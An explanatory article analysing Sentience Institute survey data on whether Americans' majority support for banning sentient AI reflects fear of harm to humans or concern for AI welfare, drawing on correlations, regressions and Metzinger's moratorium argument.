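# Is public support for banning sentient AI driven by fear for humans or concern for AI?

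## What the survey asked and how many people support a ban

Sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a computer program could ever have it. Since 2021, the Sentience Institute has asked some 6,000 US adults whether they support a worldwide ban on developing sentience in AI, and in every sample most of those with an opinion said yes. The question is part of the institute's repeated Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute is a donor-funded research organisation that studies attitudes to animals and to "digital minds".

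The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons, and people could support a ban for at least two very different ones. They might fear what a sentient machine would do to humans, or they might think it wrong to create something that can suffer, which is roughly the philosophical case for a moratorium.

People who fear sentient AI and people who are concerned for its welfare can both support a ban, but they disagree about what should happen if someone builds it anyway. Those who fear it will probably want it kept under tight control, and may see legal rights for it as another danger. Those concerned for its welfare will want welfare standards and limits on what owners may do to it. An advocate who takes majority support for a ban as a sign that the public cares about AI welfare could therefore be badly wrong about people's motives. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial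 Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, worry about a related trade-off, that publicity about AI risk may increase support for safety policies while making people less willing to give future AIs moral consideration. They draw a comparison with farmed animals, whose sentience people acknowledge without giving them much legal protection.

### Who answered and what they read

The first wave ran in November and December 2021 with 1,232 respondents, and the second in April and May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, with 1,169. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a one-off supplement that the institute ran with 1,099 people from May to July 2023. The main survey is mostly about the moral standing of AI, while the supplement focused mainly on risk and safety. A third main wave followed in November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate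 Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports two samples from that wave, one of 1,099 people recruited in the usual way and one of 1,510 from Prolific, a website where academics recruit study participants. The first sample is the same size as the supplement's by coincidence.

Apart from the Prolific group, the respondents came from Ipsos and other commercial online panels. Recruiters filled quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, and the researchers then used a method called raking to weight the answers to match census estimates. Raking adjusts each person's weight to match the sample to the census on one trait at a time, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them.

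Weighting reduces precision because a few people end up counting for a lot. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. In 2021 the design effect was 1.308, so the 1,232 respondents had an effective sample size of 942. The 2021 sample needed more correction than the main 2023 wave, as 75% of it was White and 45% was 55 or older, compared with 61% and 39% in 2023.

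| Sample | Fieldwork | Respondents | Effective sample size | Support for the ban among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First main wave | Nov–Dec 2021 | 1,232 | 942 | 57.7% |
| Second main wave | Apr–May 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 | 61.5% |
| Supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 1,082 | 69.5% |
| Third main wave | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 | 66% |
| Prolific comparison | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,510 | 1,269 | 57% |

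The survey asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in ..." *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) lists the definitions that accompanied the statement. Sentience was "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". "Robots/AIs" meant intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, existing now or in the future. Examples included virtual copies of human brains.

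Respondents read that a sentient AI could suffer and be happy, but the definition did not mention it being more powerful or dangerous than other AI. Anyone who backed the ban out of fear either already associated sentience with power or danger, or picked up that association from other questions in the survey.

### What the percentages show

Support rose by 3.8 points between the first two main waves, from 57.7% to 61.5%. This is weak evidence that opinion changed. The p-value was 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, meaning that if opinion had stayed the same, chance in sampling would still produce a difference at least this large about one time in 22. But the researchers compared 93 items and indices across the two waves, so four or five should fall below the threshold even if opinion hadn't changed on any of them.

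They therefore applied a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The standard form of the correction ranks all the p-values, and a borderline result stays significant only if nearly all the others are significant too. A p-value of 0.046 would have stayed significant only if at least 86 of the 93 comparisons had p-values of 0.05 or lower. Nine comparisons remained significant after the correction, and the ban question was not among them.

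The 2024 figure makes a real increase more believable. At 66%, support was about eight points higher than in 2021. A rough calculation from the effective sample sizes puts that difference at about three and a half standard errors, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. Pauketat and colleagues still advise caution about trends, and their own Prolific comparison supports this. Support was nine points lower in the Prolific sample, which was asked the same question in the same two months, so the choice of recruitment platform changed the result by at least as much as it had changed since 2021.

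Prolific users were more liberal, more educated and more used to AI, but the demographic traits in the researchers' model accounted for only 7.6% of the gap between the two groups on an index of support for bans. A sample that matches the census may still not match the country's opinions. This alone makes the level of support uncertain by several points, though it was at least 57% of those with an opinion in every sample.

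The supplement's 69.5% is the highest figure, eight points above the main wave, which had finished only weeks earlier. The supplement's emphasis on risk may be a clue to why people support a ban. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave and another supplement in 2025 but gives no results from either, so the 2024 figures are the latest available.

Support for a ban was higher than amateur forecasters expected. In March 2022, before publishing its data, the institute asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to guess five of the 2021 results. Pauketat (2022) reports in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that 35 of them predicted support for the ban. Their median guess was 24.4%, and three quarters of the guesses were below about 38%.

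The same forecasters came close when they predicted how many people would agree that AI may harm future generations. Their median guess was 65.7%, and the actual figure was 69.2%. So they knew that Americans found AI threatening, but still did not expect a majority to support a ban. They also guessed that 14.8% would support legal rights for sentient AIs, when 37.2% did, so underrating the public's hostility to AI cannot by itself explain their errors.

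### What "majority" means

All of these percentages exclude people who chose "No opinion". In 2021, 16.86% of respondents chose it on the ban question, slightly above the 14.94% average across the three questions about bans. Including them lowers support from 57.7% to 48%, a plurality that is still about twice what the forecasters predicted. If the share without an opinion stayed the same afterwards, support among all respondents would have been about 51% in the main 2023 wave and 55% in 2024. The claim that most Americans want the ban is therefore weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, and easier to defend for 2024 than for 2021.

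"Support" also includes everyone who chose "Somewhat agree". In the supplement, where support was highest, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports an average answer of 4.82 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint and 7 is strong agreement. Answers varied widely (standard deviation 1.91), so many people felt strongly one way or the other.

In 2021, only 34.8% of respondents thought AI sentience could ever be possible, while 23.7% thought it could not and 41.5% were unsure. Since 48% supported the ban, at least 13% of respondents, or more than a quarter of the ban's supporters, wanted to prohibit something they did not say was possible. It can be rational to support a ban as a precaution against an uncertain event, but these figures are a reason to doubt that every supporter had a worked-out view of what sentient AI would be like.

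### The two indices and the statistics

Much of the evidence about motive comes from two indexes that average responses to related statements, rather than from the ban question alone. The ban index combines that question with support for global bans on AI-enhanced humans and on robot-human hybrids. The researchers have called this index "AS Caution" (for artificial sentience), "AI Caution" and "Policy Attitudes" in different publications. The perceived threat index combines agreement that robots/AIs may be harmful "to me personally", to people in the USA, and to future generations. Its items are adapted from research on how threatened people feel by climate change.

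Each answer is scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The percentages exclude people with no opinion, but the indices include them with a score of 4. Pauketat and colleagues argue that dropping these people would weaken the analysis, and could bias it if they differ systematically from everyone else. The choice seems reasonable, though it treats having no opinion the same as being exactly in the middle.

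Two of the ban index's three items are about altering humans, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in motive. Someone with no opinion on sentient AI who strongly supports the other two bans would score 4, 7 and 7, an average of 6, and so look very cautious about artificial sentience without having expressed any view on it. Such people are probably uncommon. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, pooled the first two main waves and found a high Cronbach's alpha for both the ban index (.87) and perceived threat (.90). Alpha measures how consistently people answer the items in an index, with 1 as the maximum. But people can answer consistently for different reasons, such as finding cyborgs repugnant or worrying that machines will suffer.

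Papers that use AIMS data don't all measure support for bans in the same way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* uses the supplement and averages support for the sentience ban with support for bans on smarter-than-human AI and on the data centres needed to train it. Its measure of perceived risk adds a statement about human extinction to the three threat items. Its results are relevant to the same question, but its numbers are not interchangeable with those for the AIMS indices.

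A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of answers move together across respondents. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. In the pooled 2021 and 2023 data, for example, exposure to AI and political orientation were barely correlated, at -.06. Respondents also imagined a future full of sentient AI, and their expectations that AI welfare would be an important issue there and that advocacy for AI rights would be necessary were strongly correlated, at .80. By the traditional rule of thumb, .1 is small, .3 is medium and .5 is large. Pauketat and colleagues also cite newer benchmarks, based on results from preregistered psychology studies, by which .16 is medium and .41 is large.

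Correlations can mislead when a third factor influences both answers. Suppose older people felt more threatened by AI and, for unrelated reasons, also supported bans more. Feeling threatened and supporting bans would then correlate even if neither affected the other. A regression addresses this by estimating what each predictor adds while holding the others fixed. In effect, it compares people of the same age who differ in how threatened they feel.

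A standardised coefficient, β, gives the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. The ban index had a standard deviation of 1.73 in the pooled data, so a β of .30 would mean a shift of about half a point on the seven-point scale. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* treats coefficients below .20 as small, those from .20 to .50 as moderate and those above .50 as large.

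A regression can control only for what the researchers measured, and it does not show which attitude came first. Some people may support a ban because they feel threatened by AI. Others may simply dislike AI and agree with any statement that sounds critical of it, including the ban and the survey items about threat. Both groups' answers would look the same in a single survey.

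## Evidence that people fear harm to humans

The simplest explanation for the ban's popularity is that people think AI is dangerous and expect sentient AI to be more so. If so, people who feel more threatened by AI should support bans more strongly, and they do. In pooled 2021 and 2023 data from 2,401 respondents, Pauketat and colleagues found a correlation of .47 between perceived threat and the ban index. The next strongest correlation with the index was .17, for political orientation, with conservatives slightly more in favour.

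Perceived threat and support for bans correlate at .47, so differences in perceived threat statistically account for about 22% (.47 squared) of the differences in support. Other motives and random noise in people's answers make up the rest. Noise is probably the smaller part, because the standard correction for unreliable measurement (dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas) raises the 22% only to about 28%.

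A correlation describes how people differ from one another, so the 22% is not the share of supporters who are afraid. If everyone feared AI equally, the correlation would be zero even if fear were the reason for all the support. Predicted scores are easier to interpret. On the straight line that best fits the pooled data, someone who averages 2 on the threat questions ("disagree") has a predicted ban score of about 3.4, which is mild opposition, while someone who averages 6 has a predicted score of about 5.3. Someone at the midpoint on threat has a predicted score of about 4.4, which is slight support, so the typical person does not need to feel threatened to favour bans a little.

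Pauketat and colleagues had already seen the link in the 2021 data. They thought it might reflect a fear of AI changing society, lowering the moral status of humans or endangering human existence, "amongst other possibilities". Only the fear for human existence is clearly a fear of physical harm.

Changes over time add little evidence about whether fear drives support for the ban. Perceived threat rose between 2021 and 2023, and Pauketat and colleagues list this among the nine changes that remained significant after correction. Support for the ban also rose, but that change did not remain significant. The fitted line implies that the ban index would rise only about half as much as perceived threat, so a modest increase in fear could easily produce a change in support too small to detect.

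### The regression on the 2023 supplement

Justin Bullock and four colleagues, including Pauketat and Anthis, ran a more demanding test in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. They could not preregister their hypotheses because the institute had already collected the supplement data they used. Their outcome was average support for the bans on AI sentience, smarter-than-human AI and large data centres. They measured perceived risk with the three threat items and the extinction item. Average answers to these four items ranged from 3.86 for extinction, just below the midpoint, to 5.07 for harm to future generations.

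Perceived risk and support for bans correlated at .64, sharing about 41% of their variance. The researchers then ran a three-stage regression to test whether perceived risk still predicted support after controlling for people's backgrounds and trust. The first stage included only demographic traits, political orientation and exposure to AI. The second added trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies, and the third added perceived risk.

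| Predictor of support for bans (β) | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | – | .20 | .12 |
| Trust in AI companies | – | −.11 | .05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | – | −.39 | −.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | .59 |
| Variance explained | 6% | 20% | 46% |

Demographics explained very little. Women were somewhat more supportive than men (β = .17), and conservatives more than liberals (β = .11). Perceived risk had by far the largest coefficient in the final model (.59). For two people with the same demographics and levels of trust, the model predicts that the one who scores 1.6 points higher on perceived risk will score almost a point higher on support for bans. Adding trust to the model hardly changed the coefficient for political orientation (β = .10), but adding perceived risk reduced it to .04, which was no longer significant. Conservatives'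 greater support for bans therefore seems to be linked to their higher perceived risk.

In a parallel model, perceived risk also predicted support for policies that would only slow AI development, such as government regulation and public campaigns, but less strongly (β = .49).

This is the best statistical evidence for the fear explanation, but it cannot show that fear matters more than concern for AI, because the model's only other predictors were trust and demographics, with no measure of moral concern. The supplement had questions about how people think AIs should be treated, including language models that could suffer, so the data for a direct comparison exist.

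The outcome measure is also a problem, because it averages support for a ban on sentient AI with support for bans on smarter-than-human AI and the data centres needed to train it. People who warn of an AI catastrophe most want to stop the last two, so the measure was bound to correlate strongly with perceived risk. Neither this analysis nor the earlier one gives a correlation for the sentience question alone, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. An average of several answers usually correlates more strongly with other measures than the separate answers do. Given the alpha of .79 and the combined measure's correlation of .64 with perceived risk, the three bans must each correlate with perceived risk at about .54 on average. The sentience ban's correlation could be as low as .3 only if the other two averaged about .65. The sentience ban therefore probably has a substantial link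 with perceived risk of its own, though the .64 overstates it.

A less obvious weakness is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Every risk statement was worded so that agreeing meant seeing danger, and every ban statement so that agreeing meant wanting a ban. People with a habit of agreeing would strengthen the correlation even if they weren't afraid. The supplement shows signs of this habit. In an article on the survey's policy implications, the Sentience Institute reports that 71% supported government regulation to slow AI development and 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These figures add up to 108%, so some people probably agreed with both.

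Bullock's team ran a common check for distortions that arise when all the answers come from one survey. A single factor accounted for 37% of the variance across their main variables, below the conventional warning level of 50%. They describe this as suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right, because a tendency to agree with survey statements could inflate a correlation without accounting for most of the variance.

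### What trust adds

In the second stage, people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support bans, but this relationship disappeared once the model included perceived risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* suggests that trust in companies may matter mostly because people who trust the developers see less danger, and so less need for a ban. That would fit the fear explanation well, but the results would look the same if people who already find AI dangerous instead came to distrust the companies that make it.

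Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI, measured as a single index, still predicted support for bans, though less strongly (β = −.16). Some people may therefore support bans because they find these products unreliable, apart from any specific harm they expect from them.

Trust in government had practically no correlation with support for bans on its own (−.01), but it predicted more support once the model held the other kinds of trust fixed. People who trust government also tend to trust AI companies and AI products, and that trust goes with opposing bans, so the two associations cancel out in the simple correlation. Two of the three questions in the government index asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Agreeing with them may mean only that a person thinks a ban could work, which doesn't explain why they would want one. When the researchers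 used only the question that mentions trust, the coefficient for government fell to .08, compared with .61 for perceived risk.

The trust results fit fear of harm to humans better than concern for AI. The questions about companies were about whether developers put safety before profits and whether they can control every version of their AI. Both concern possible harm to humans. But people who trusted AI less also tended to see more risk in it (r = −.43), so the trust results partly repeat the evidence on perceived risk.

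### Higher support in a survey about risk

Support for the ban on AI sentience was eight points higher in the supplement than in the main 2023 wave, although the question was identical.

In the main survey, the ban question was in a section with statements about torturing sentient AIs, experimenting on them and making them work without their consent. Support for the ban was higher among people who had instead been answering questions about human extinction and uncontrollable AI. If people mainly supported the ban for the AI's sake, one would expect support to be higher in the section about mistreating AIs.

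The researchers caution that differences between the two surveys could come from the later date, the different questions or chance. Chance is the least likely explanation, since the gap is more than three and a half standard errors by a rough calculation. The date is harder to rule out. Although the supplement began in the same month that the main wave ended, much of its fieldwork came after the publicity around a statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. The statement, signed by many prominent AI researchers, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

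*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* acknowledges that its questions' focus on risk and safety may have steered people's answers. But this could have happened without fear. Someone who has just endorsed bans on smarter-than-human AI and large data centres may also endorse a ban on sentient AI to be consistent. In the main survey, reading that sentient AIs deserve respect may have made some people more comfortable with creating them, which would lower support for a ban without showing why the remaining supporters wanted one.

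Even if the emphasis on danger caused the whole gap, it would explain only eight points. In the main survey, more than 60% of those with an opinion supported the ban, and their motives could be quite different from those of people who could be persuaded by a few questions about extinction.

The main survey allows a much better test than comparing two separate surveys. Pauketat and colleagues put the questions about threat and the question about a ban in different sections and showed the sections in random order, so about half the respondents rated the threat from AI before they reached the ban question. If support for a ban were higher in that group, neither the date nor the make-up of the sample could explain it. The test would not be perfect, because the threat section also contained questions about how connected AIs are to humans, which could themselves affect support.

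### Whether people fear sentience itself

For fear to explain support for this ban, people must think that sentience makes AI more dangerous. The survey had no question about this. The three threat statements are about "robots/AIs" in general, so someone could agree with all three while thinking about lost jobs or military drones.

The questionnaires do not support a later remark by some of the institute's researchers that people saw AIs described as sentient as more threatening. For the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues removed the word "sentient" from many of the statements they took from the main survey, to compare reactions to AIs with and without it. But the threat statements had never contained the word and are identical in both surveys, so any difference in the answers must come from the surrounding questions, the date or the sample. The average across the three threat statements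 was also higher in the supplement, where many other statements had lost the word "sentient". It was about 4.8, compared with 4.5 in the pooled main waves, although the pooled figure includes people who answered before ChatGPT existed.

Ratings of current large language models offer some indirect evidence on how people connect feelings with danger. Respondents to the supplement rated how far these models have each of 14 capacities, and Pauketat and colleagues used factor analysis to find which ratings tend to go together. "Seeking power" was grouped with having motives and deciding one's own goals. Having feelings and experiencing emotions formed a separate group, only weakly linked to the first. So people do not seem to assume that a machine with feelings also wants power. Self-awareness had some connection with every group. If respondents took "sentience" to mean self-awareness, despite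 the definition on the screen, they may have imagined a more frightening machine.

Pauketat and colleagues speculate that science fiction, where sentient machines tend to turn on their makers, may make people feel more threatened by AI, but their data give the idea little support. People who thought reality matches science fiction saw only slightly more risk from AI and were more inclined to trust it.

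Fear alone also doesn't easily explain the relative popularity of the bans. The Sentience Institute reports that 63% of people in the supplement supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, about six points fewer than supported the ban on sentience. Greater intelligence is the more obvious danger, so a frightened public might be expected to support that ban more. One possible explanation is that smarter machines would be useful, for example in medicine, while sentience has no clear benefit to weigh against the risk. People could therefore be less afraid of sentient AI and still be more willing to ban it.

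Fear of extinction also cannot account for all the support. In the same survey, 48% of people with an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. At least three in ten supporters of the sentience ban, roughly, did not agree, so any fear they had was of something milder.

### What the researchers conclude

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* makes the strongest statement about fear. It concludes that Americans are concerned about AI harming them and humanity as a whole, and that this concern predicts support for slowing or banning advanced AI. The paper calls the link intuitive, given the human desire to survive and similar findings on climate change and nuclear power. But it also says that its data could not test cause and effect, and it calls for experiments. The conclusion is reasonable for the three bans taken together, but it doesn't establish that fear is the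 main reason people support the ban on sentience.

The Sentience Institute usually discusses the bans in terms of safety in its public statements. In its announcement of the 2023 results, it quotes Pauketat as saying the public wants more safety and caution than the AI industry has shown. In its policy article, the institute lists the ban on sentient AI among measures that would protect humanity from powerful and possibly uncontrollable systems, and tells AI safety advocates that they can expect the public to be receptive to strong proposals.

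In the same article, the Sentience Institute is more tentative about motives. It suggests that support for bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids might reflect a general sense of risk from all advanced AI. It adds that people might also want to keep sentience distinctively human, fear losing control, or prefer things as they are. It calls for more research before anyone turns these answers into policy directives, but ends by urging policymakers to act decisively on the public's concerns.

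## Evidence that people are concerned for the AI

The possibility that sentient AI might suffer is a reason to ban it even if it poses no danger to humans. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, proposed for this reason a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them. In their report on the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues write that his proposal partly inspired the ban index. They also classed the ban questions among actions and policies that people might support "to benefit sentient AIs". So the researchers wrote the ban questions at least partly with AI welfare in mind, though respondents may not have been thinking of it when they answered.

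### The argument for a moratorium

Metzinger uses the term "negative phenomenology" for any conscious experience that a system would avoid if it had the choice. Evolution has already produced a vast amount of it in animals, and he wants to prevent a second "explosion" in machines. Conscious machines might never exist, or they might come to far outnumber humans. At most a few million people, mainly researchers and policymakers, would be directly responsible for what those machines went through.

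Metzinger argues that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons, especially when the increase could be dramatic and irreversible. Creating conscious machines carries that risk, and nobody can calculate how large it is because there is no good theory of consciousness, and no good theory of suffering that applies to hardware as well as brains. He thinks it is unethical to take a risk that could be this serious and can't be calculated. He pairs the ban with a duty to fund research on artificial suffering, which could lead to lifting the ban before 2050 or extending it.

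As a start on that research, he lists four conditions a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. That model must include states with a negative value, such as frustrated preferences. And the system must be unable to recognize those states as mere representations and so distance itself from them, which he calls "transparency". Engineers might therefore one day build conscious AI that cannot suffer because it lacks one of the other three conditions. For now, he would forbid deliberately creating even a rudimentary conscious self.

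The list does not include power or intelligence, and Metzinger points out that a system with fairly low intelligence might still suffer intensely. Someone who accepts his argument therefore has a reason to ban even a sentient machine that could never hurt anyone, which fear of AI alone would not provide.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the proposal unsound as it stands because of a category error common in discussions of AI. But Metzinger's assumption that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness is a more important weakness for interpreting the survey. Someone who rejects that assumption could care just as much about AIs and look forward to a world with many happy ones. The survey's definition of sentience mentioned happiness as well as suffering, so concern for AI could have led some respondents to oppose the ban.

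### How much concern people express

Many Americans express concern for sentient AI. In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues found that 71.1% of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 56.0% supported a global ban on applications that put the welfare of robots/AIs at risk. In the supplement, 67.9% agreed that we must avoid causing unnecessary suffering to large language models if they develop the capacity to suffer. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, a Sentience Institute article, calls the public's concern for AI welfare "surprisingly high". It also mentions Metzinger's moratorium alongside the ban result, but as an example of expert worry, not an explanation of public opinion.

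The statement about language models is the closest to Metzinger's reasoning, but it is easy to accept because it applies only if the models can suffer and rules out only unnecessary suffering. Fewer people agreed with more demanding statements. In 2021, 74.9% thought sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48.3% thought they belong in the moral circle (the set of beings whose interests count morally). About a quarter agreed that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world today, and few would consider joining a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs.

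The 2021 respondents were also more willing to ban the development of sentience than to ban making sentient AIs work without their consent. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that advocates might therefore achieve more in the near term by campaigning against the creation of sentient AI than for labour standards. That is sensible advice for someone who wants to protect AIs, but the difference in support casts some doubt on whether the public shares this aim. A person who wants the ban for the AI's sake would presumably object to forced labour as well. However, the researchers note that some people may not think "consent" applies to a machine.

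By late 2024, the typical respondent leaned towards bans and towards seeing AI as a threat, but was neutral about how sentient AIs should be treated. In the third main wave, Pauketat and colleagues report averages of 4.82 for the ban index, 4.72 for perceived threat, and 3.98 for six statements about the treatment of sentient AIs, on scales where 4 is the midpoint. The comparison is a little unfair, because agreeing that AI "may be harmful" takes less conviction than agreeing with one of the six statements, that AI welfare is one of the world's most important issues.

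### How many supporters of the ban are concerned

In the main 2023 wave, 61.5% supported the ban and 71.1% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect. These figures add up to 132.6%, so if both describe the same people, at least 32.6% held both views, or about 53% of the ban's supporters. In the supplement, 69.5% supported the ban and 67.9% wanted to avoid unnecessary suffering in language models. By the same calculation, at least 54% of the ban's supporters there held both views.

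Each percentage leaves out people with no opinion on that question, so the two do not describe exactly the same people. The difference is probably small, since someone with no view on one question about sentient AI is likely to have no view on the other. But if 17% had no opinion on each question, roughly as in 2021, the least favourable combination of answers would reduce the guaranteed minimum from about half of supporters to about a fifth.

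Probably well over half of the ban's supporters also agree that sentient AIs deserve respect. If the two views were unrelated, 71% of supporters would agree, the same as everyone else. So a large overlap is poor evidence of motive. Most supporters presumably also think that cruelty to dogs is wrong, but that isn't why they want to ban sentient AI. If concern for AI were a common reason for supporting the ban, supporters would probably be more concerned than opponents.

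### Whether concern predicts support

Concern for the AI does not seem to drive support for a ban. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between their index of support for a ban and moral consideration of sentient AIs. They had designed the ban index as a measure of moral consideration, but it did not fit the pattern of their other measures, including those for animals and the environment, which tended to correlate with one another. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, they instead group it with perceived threat as an attitude towards AI.

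In the pooled data, Pauketat and colleagues report weak negative correlations between the ban index and several answers one would expect from people concerned for AI. Most of these answers come from the part of the survey where people imagined a future full of sentient AIs.

| Answer | Correlation with ban index | Correlation with perceived threat | Correlation with ban index, holding threat constant |
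|---|---|---|---|
| Current AIs have minds | −.12 | −.15 | −.06 |
| AI welfare will be an important social issue | −.11 | −.14 | −.05 |
| Advocacy for AI rights will be necessary | −.14 | −.18 | −.06 |
| It will be important to reduce the share of unhappy AIs | −.06 | −.06 | −.04 |

The last column, which the researchers did not report, is calculated from their published correlations and shows how far fear explains the negative results. People who feel threatened by AI are more likely to support bans (r = .47) and less likely to see a need for AI rights advocacy (r = −.18). These two links alone would produce a correlation of about −.08 between supporting bans and seeing a need for advocacy (.47 × −.18). Subtracting this from the observed −.14 leaves about −.06. Dividing that by √(1 − .47²) × √(1 − .18²), or about .87, gives the partial correlation, which is still −.06 after rounding.

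Fear accounts for more than half of the negative link between seeing a need for AI rights advocacy and supporting bans. But among people who feel equally threatened, those who see a need for advocacy are still very slightly less likely to support bans. If concern for AI were a major reason for supporting bans, they should be more likely to do so. The regressions in the pooled data, which also control for demographics and beliefs about AI minds, show similar results. The ban index had no significant relationship with any of the three expectations about welfare, advocacy or unhappiness, with coefficients from −.01 to −.03.

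This evidence has limits. People could expect AI welfare to become an important issue without thinking that it should. Half of the mind perception score measures whether people see AIs as analytical and rational, which is not a reason to worry about their suffering. The ban index also includes the two questions about altering humans, but people answered all three questions so similarly that including these two is unlikely to obscure a strong positive link between concern and support for the sentience ban.

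Political views are further evidence against concern for AI as the main motive. Liberals were slightly more likely than conservatives to expect a need for AI rights advocacy, while conservatives were slightly more likely to support the bans. If concern for AI were the main reason for support, one would expect liberals to support the bans more.

One result favours the concern explanation. After controlling for other factors, people who supported the bans were slightly more likely to expect humans to treat sentient AIs cruelly (β = .05). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that these people may recognise that developing sentient AI could lead to more cruelty, which is close to Metzinger's reasoning. But the effect is tiny: someone who strongly supports all three bans would score only about a quarter of a point higher on the five-point scale for expecting cruelty than an otherwise similar person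 who strongly opposes them. Without the controls, the correlation is zero. Perceived threat had the same coefficient of .05, so the result may simply reflect pessimism about a future with AI. People who expect cruelty also don't necessarily object to it.

### Two groups that could cancel out

Some people could support the ban out of concern for AI even if the correlation between concern and support is near zero. For example, everyone who opposes the ban might score 4 out of 7 on concern for AI, while half of the supporters care a great deal and score 6, and the other half are frightened, care little and score 2. Both groups would then average 4, and the correlation would be zero, even though half of the supporters were motivated by concern.

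Holding perceived threat constant should remove some of this cancelling, but it did not reveal a positive link. People who are concerned for AI may also disagree about the ban, which could cause a second kind of cancelling. Some may support it to prevent suffering, as Metzinger does, while others may be enthusiasts who oppose it because they think of AIs as having minds and want more of them. The pooled data are consistent with there being such enthusiasts. People who used or read about AI more were more likely to see a need for AI rights advocacy (r = .34) and slightly less likely to support bans (r = −.08).

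The 2021 results may offer slight evidence that some people support bans out of concern for AIs. Respondents who said that most people important to them think AIs cannot have feelings scored higher on both moral concern for AIs and support for bans. Some of them may have believed AIs could have feelings, expected other people to ignore this, and wanted a ban for that reason. Pauketat and colleagues found the result too ambiguous to interpret, partly because it depends on a single question, and called for research on how much of people's caution comes from AI's potential sentience.

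The published averages cannot show whether supporters include one group concerned for AI and another afraid of it, but the public data could. If they do, supporters' concern scores should be more spread out than opponents'. Concern should also predict support among people who do not feel threatened, even if it doesn't in the sample as a whole.

### Whether fear reduces concern

Fear and concern may also affect each other. In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues speculated that there may be a trade-off between attention to AI risk and moral consideration, based on the negative correlations from 2021 and on changes between the first two waves. Between those waves, perceived threat rose, while agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 74.9% to 71.1%. Support for welfare standards also fell, but neither fall was statistically significant.

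Moral concern for specific kinds of AI, by contrast, tended to increase, and significantly so for animal-like companion robots. In a later summary of the surveys, Pauketat and colleagues go further, reporting significant increases in moral concern, belief in AI minds, perceived threat and support for bans on sentience-related technologies. Fear and concern would be unlikely to rise together if fear were simply replacing concern. The release of ChatGPT between the two survey waves could have increased both by making AI seem more dangerous and more like a mind.

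A theory from psychology may explain the suggested trade-off. In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) distinguish moral agents, who can do right or wrong, from moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. Most adults are both, but the theory holds that people tend to see someone as mainly one or the other. A typical moral event has two roles, such as thief and victim, and people continue to see a person in the same role when they judge them in other situations.

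In one of Gray and Wegner's studies, 69 people imagined that Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Pictures showed Sam and Roger as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants held Sam more responsible when he was an adult and thought Roger felt more pain when he was a child. Across seven studies, Gray and Wegner found the same trade-off between perceived responsibility and perceived sensitivity to pain for people who do good as for people who do harm. Participants were more willing to inflict pain on people who had done good than on people who had done nothing.

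Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who picture a sentient machine as a villain will find it harder to picture it as a victim, even after reading a definition that mentions suffering. Some experiments support this. In a preregistered experiment with 720 people, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that participants saw an agent as less of a moral patient after it acted immorally. The effect also spilled over from one AI to attitudes towards other AIs. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* similarly found that people attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones.

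Typecasting may not be the right explanation. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* interprets its results as dehumanisation, in which people deny human qualities to those who do harm. *The Agency of Harmful Agents* found that people also see those who do harm as having less agency, whereas typecasting predicts that harmful agents will seem strongly agentic. But both dehumanisation and typecasting predict that people who see AI as harmful will have less sympathy for it.

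In the pooled AIMS data, perceived threat is at most weakly linked to lower concern for AI. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that people who perceived more threat saw slightly less need for AI rights advocacy (β = −.06), but were not significantly more or less likely to expect AI welfare to be an important issue. These results don't directly test either account. Agreeing that AI "may be harmful" is different from watching an AI do something wrong, and respondents may have been thinking of AI as a dangerous tool rather than as a villain or a victim.

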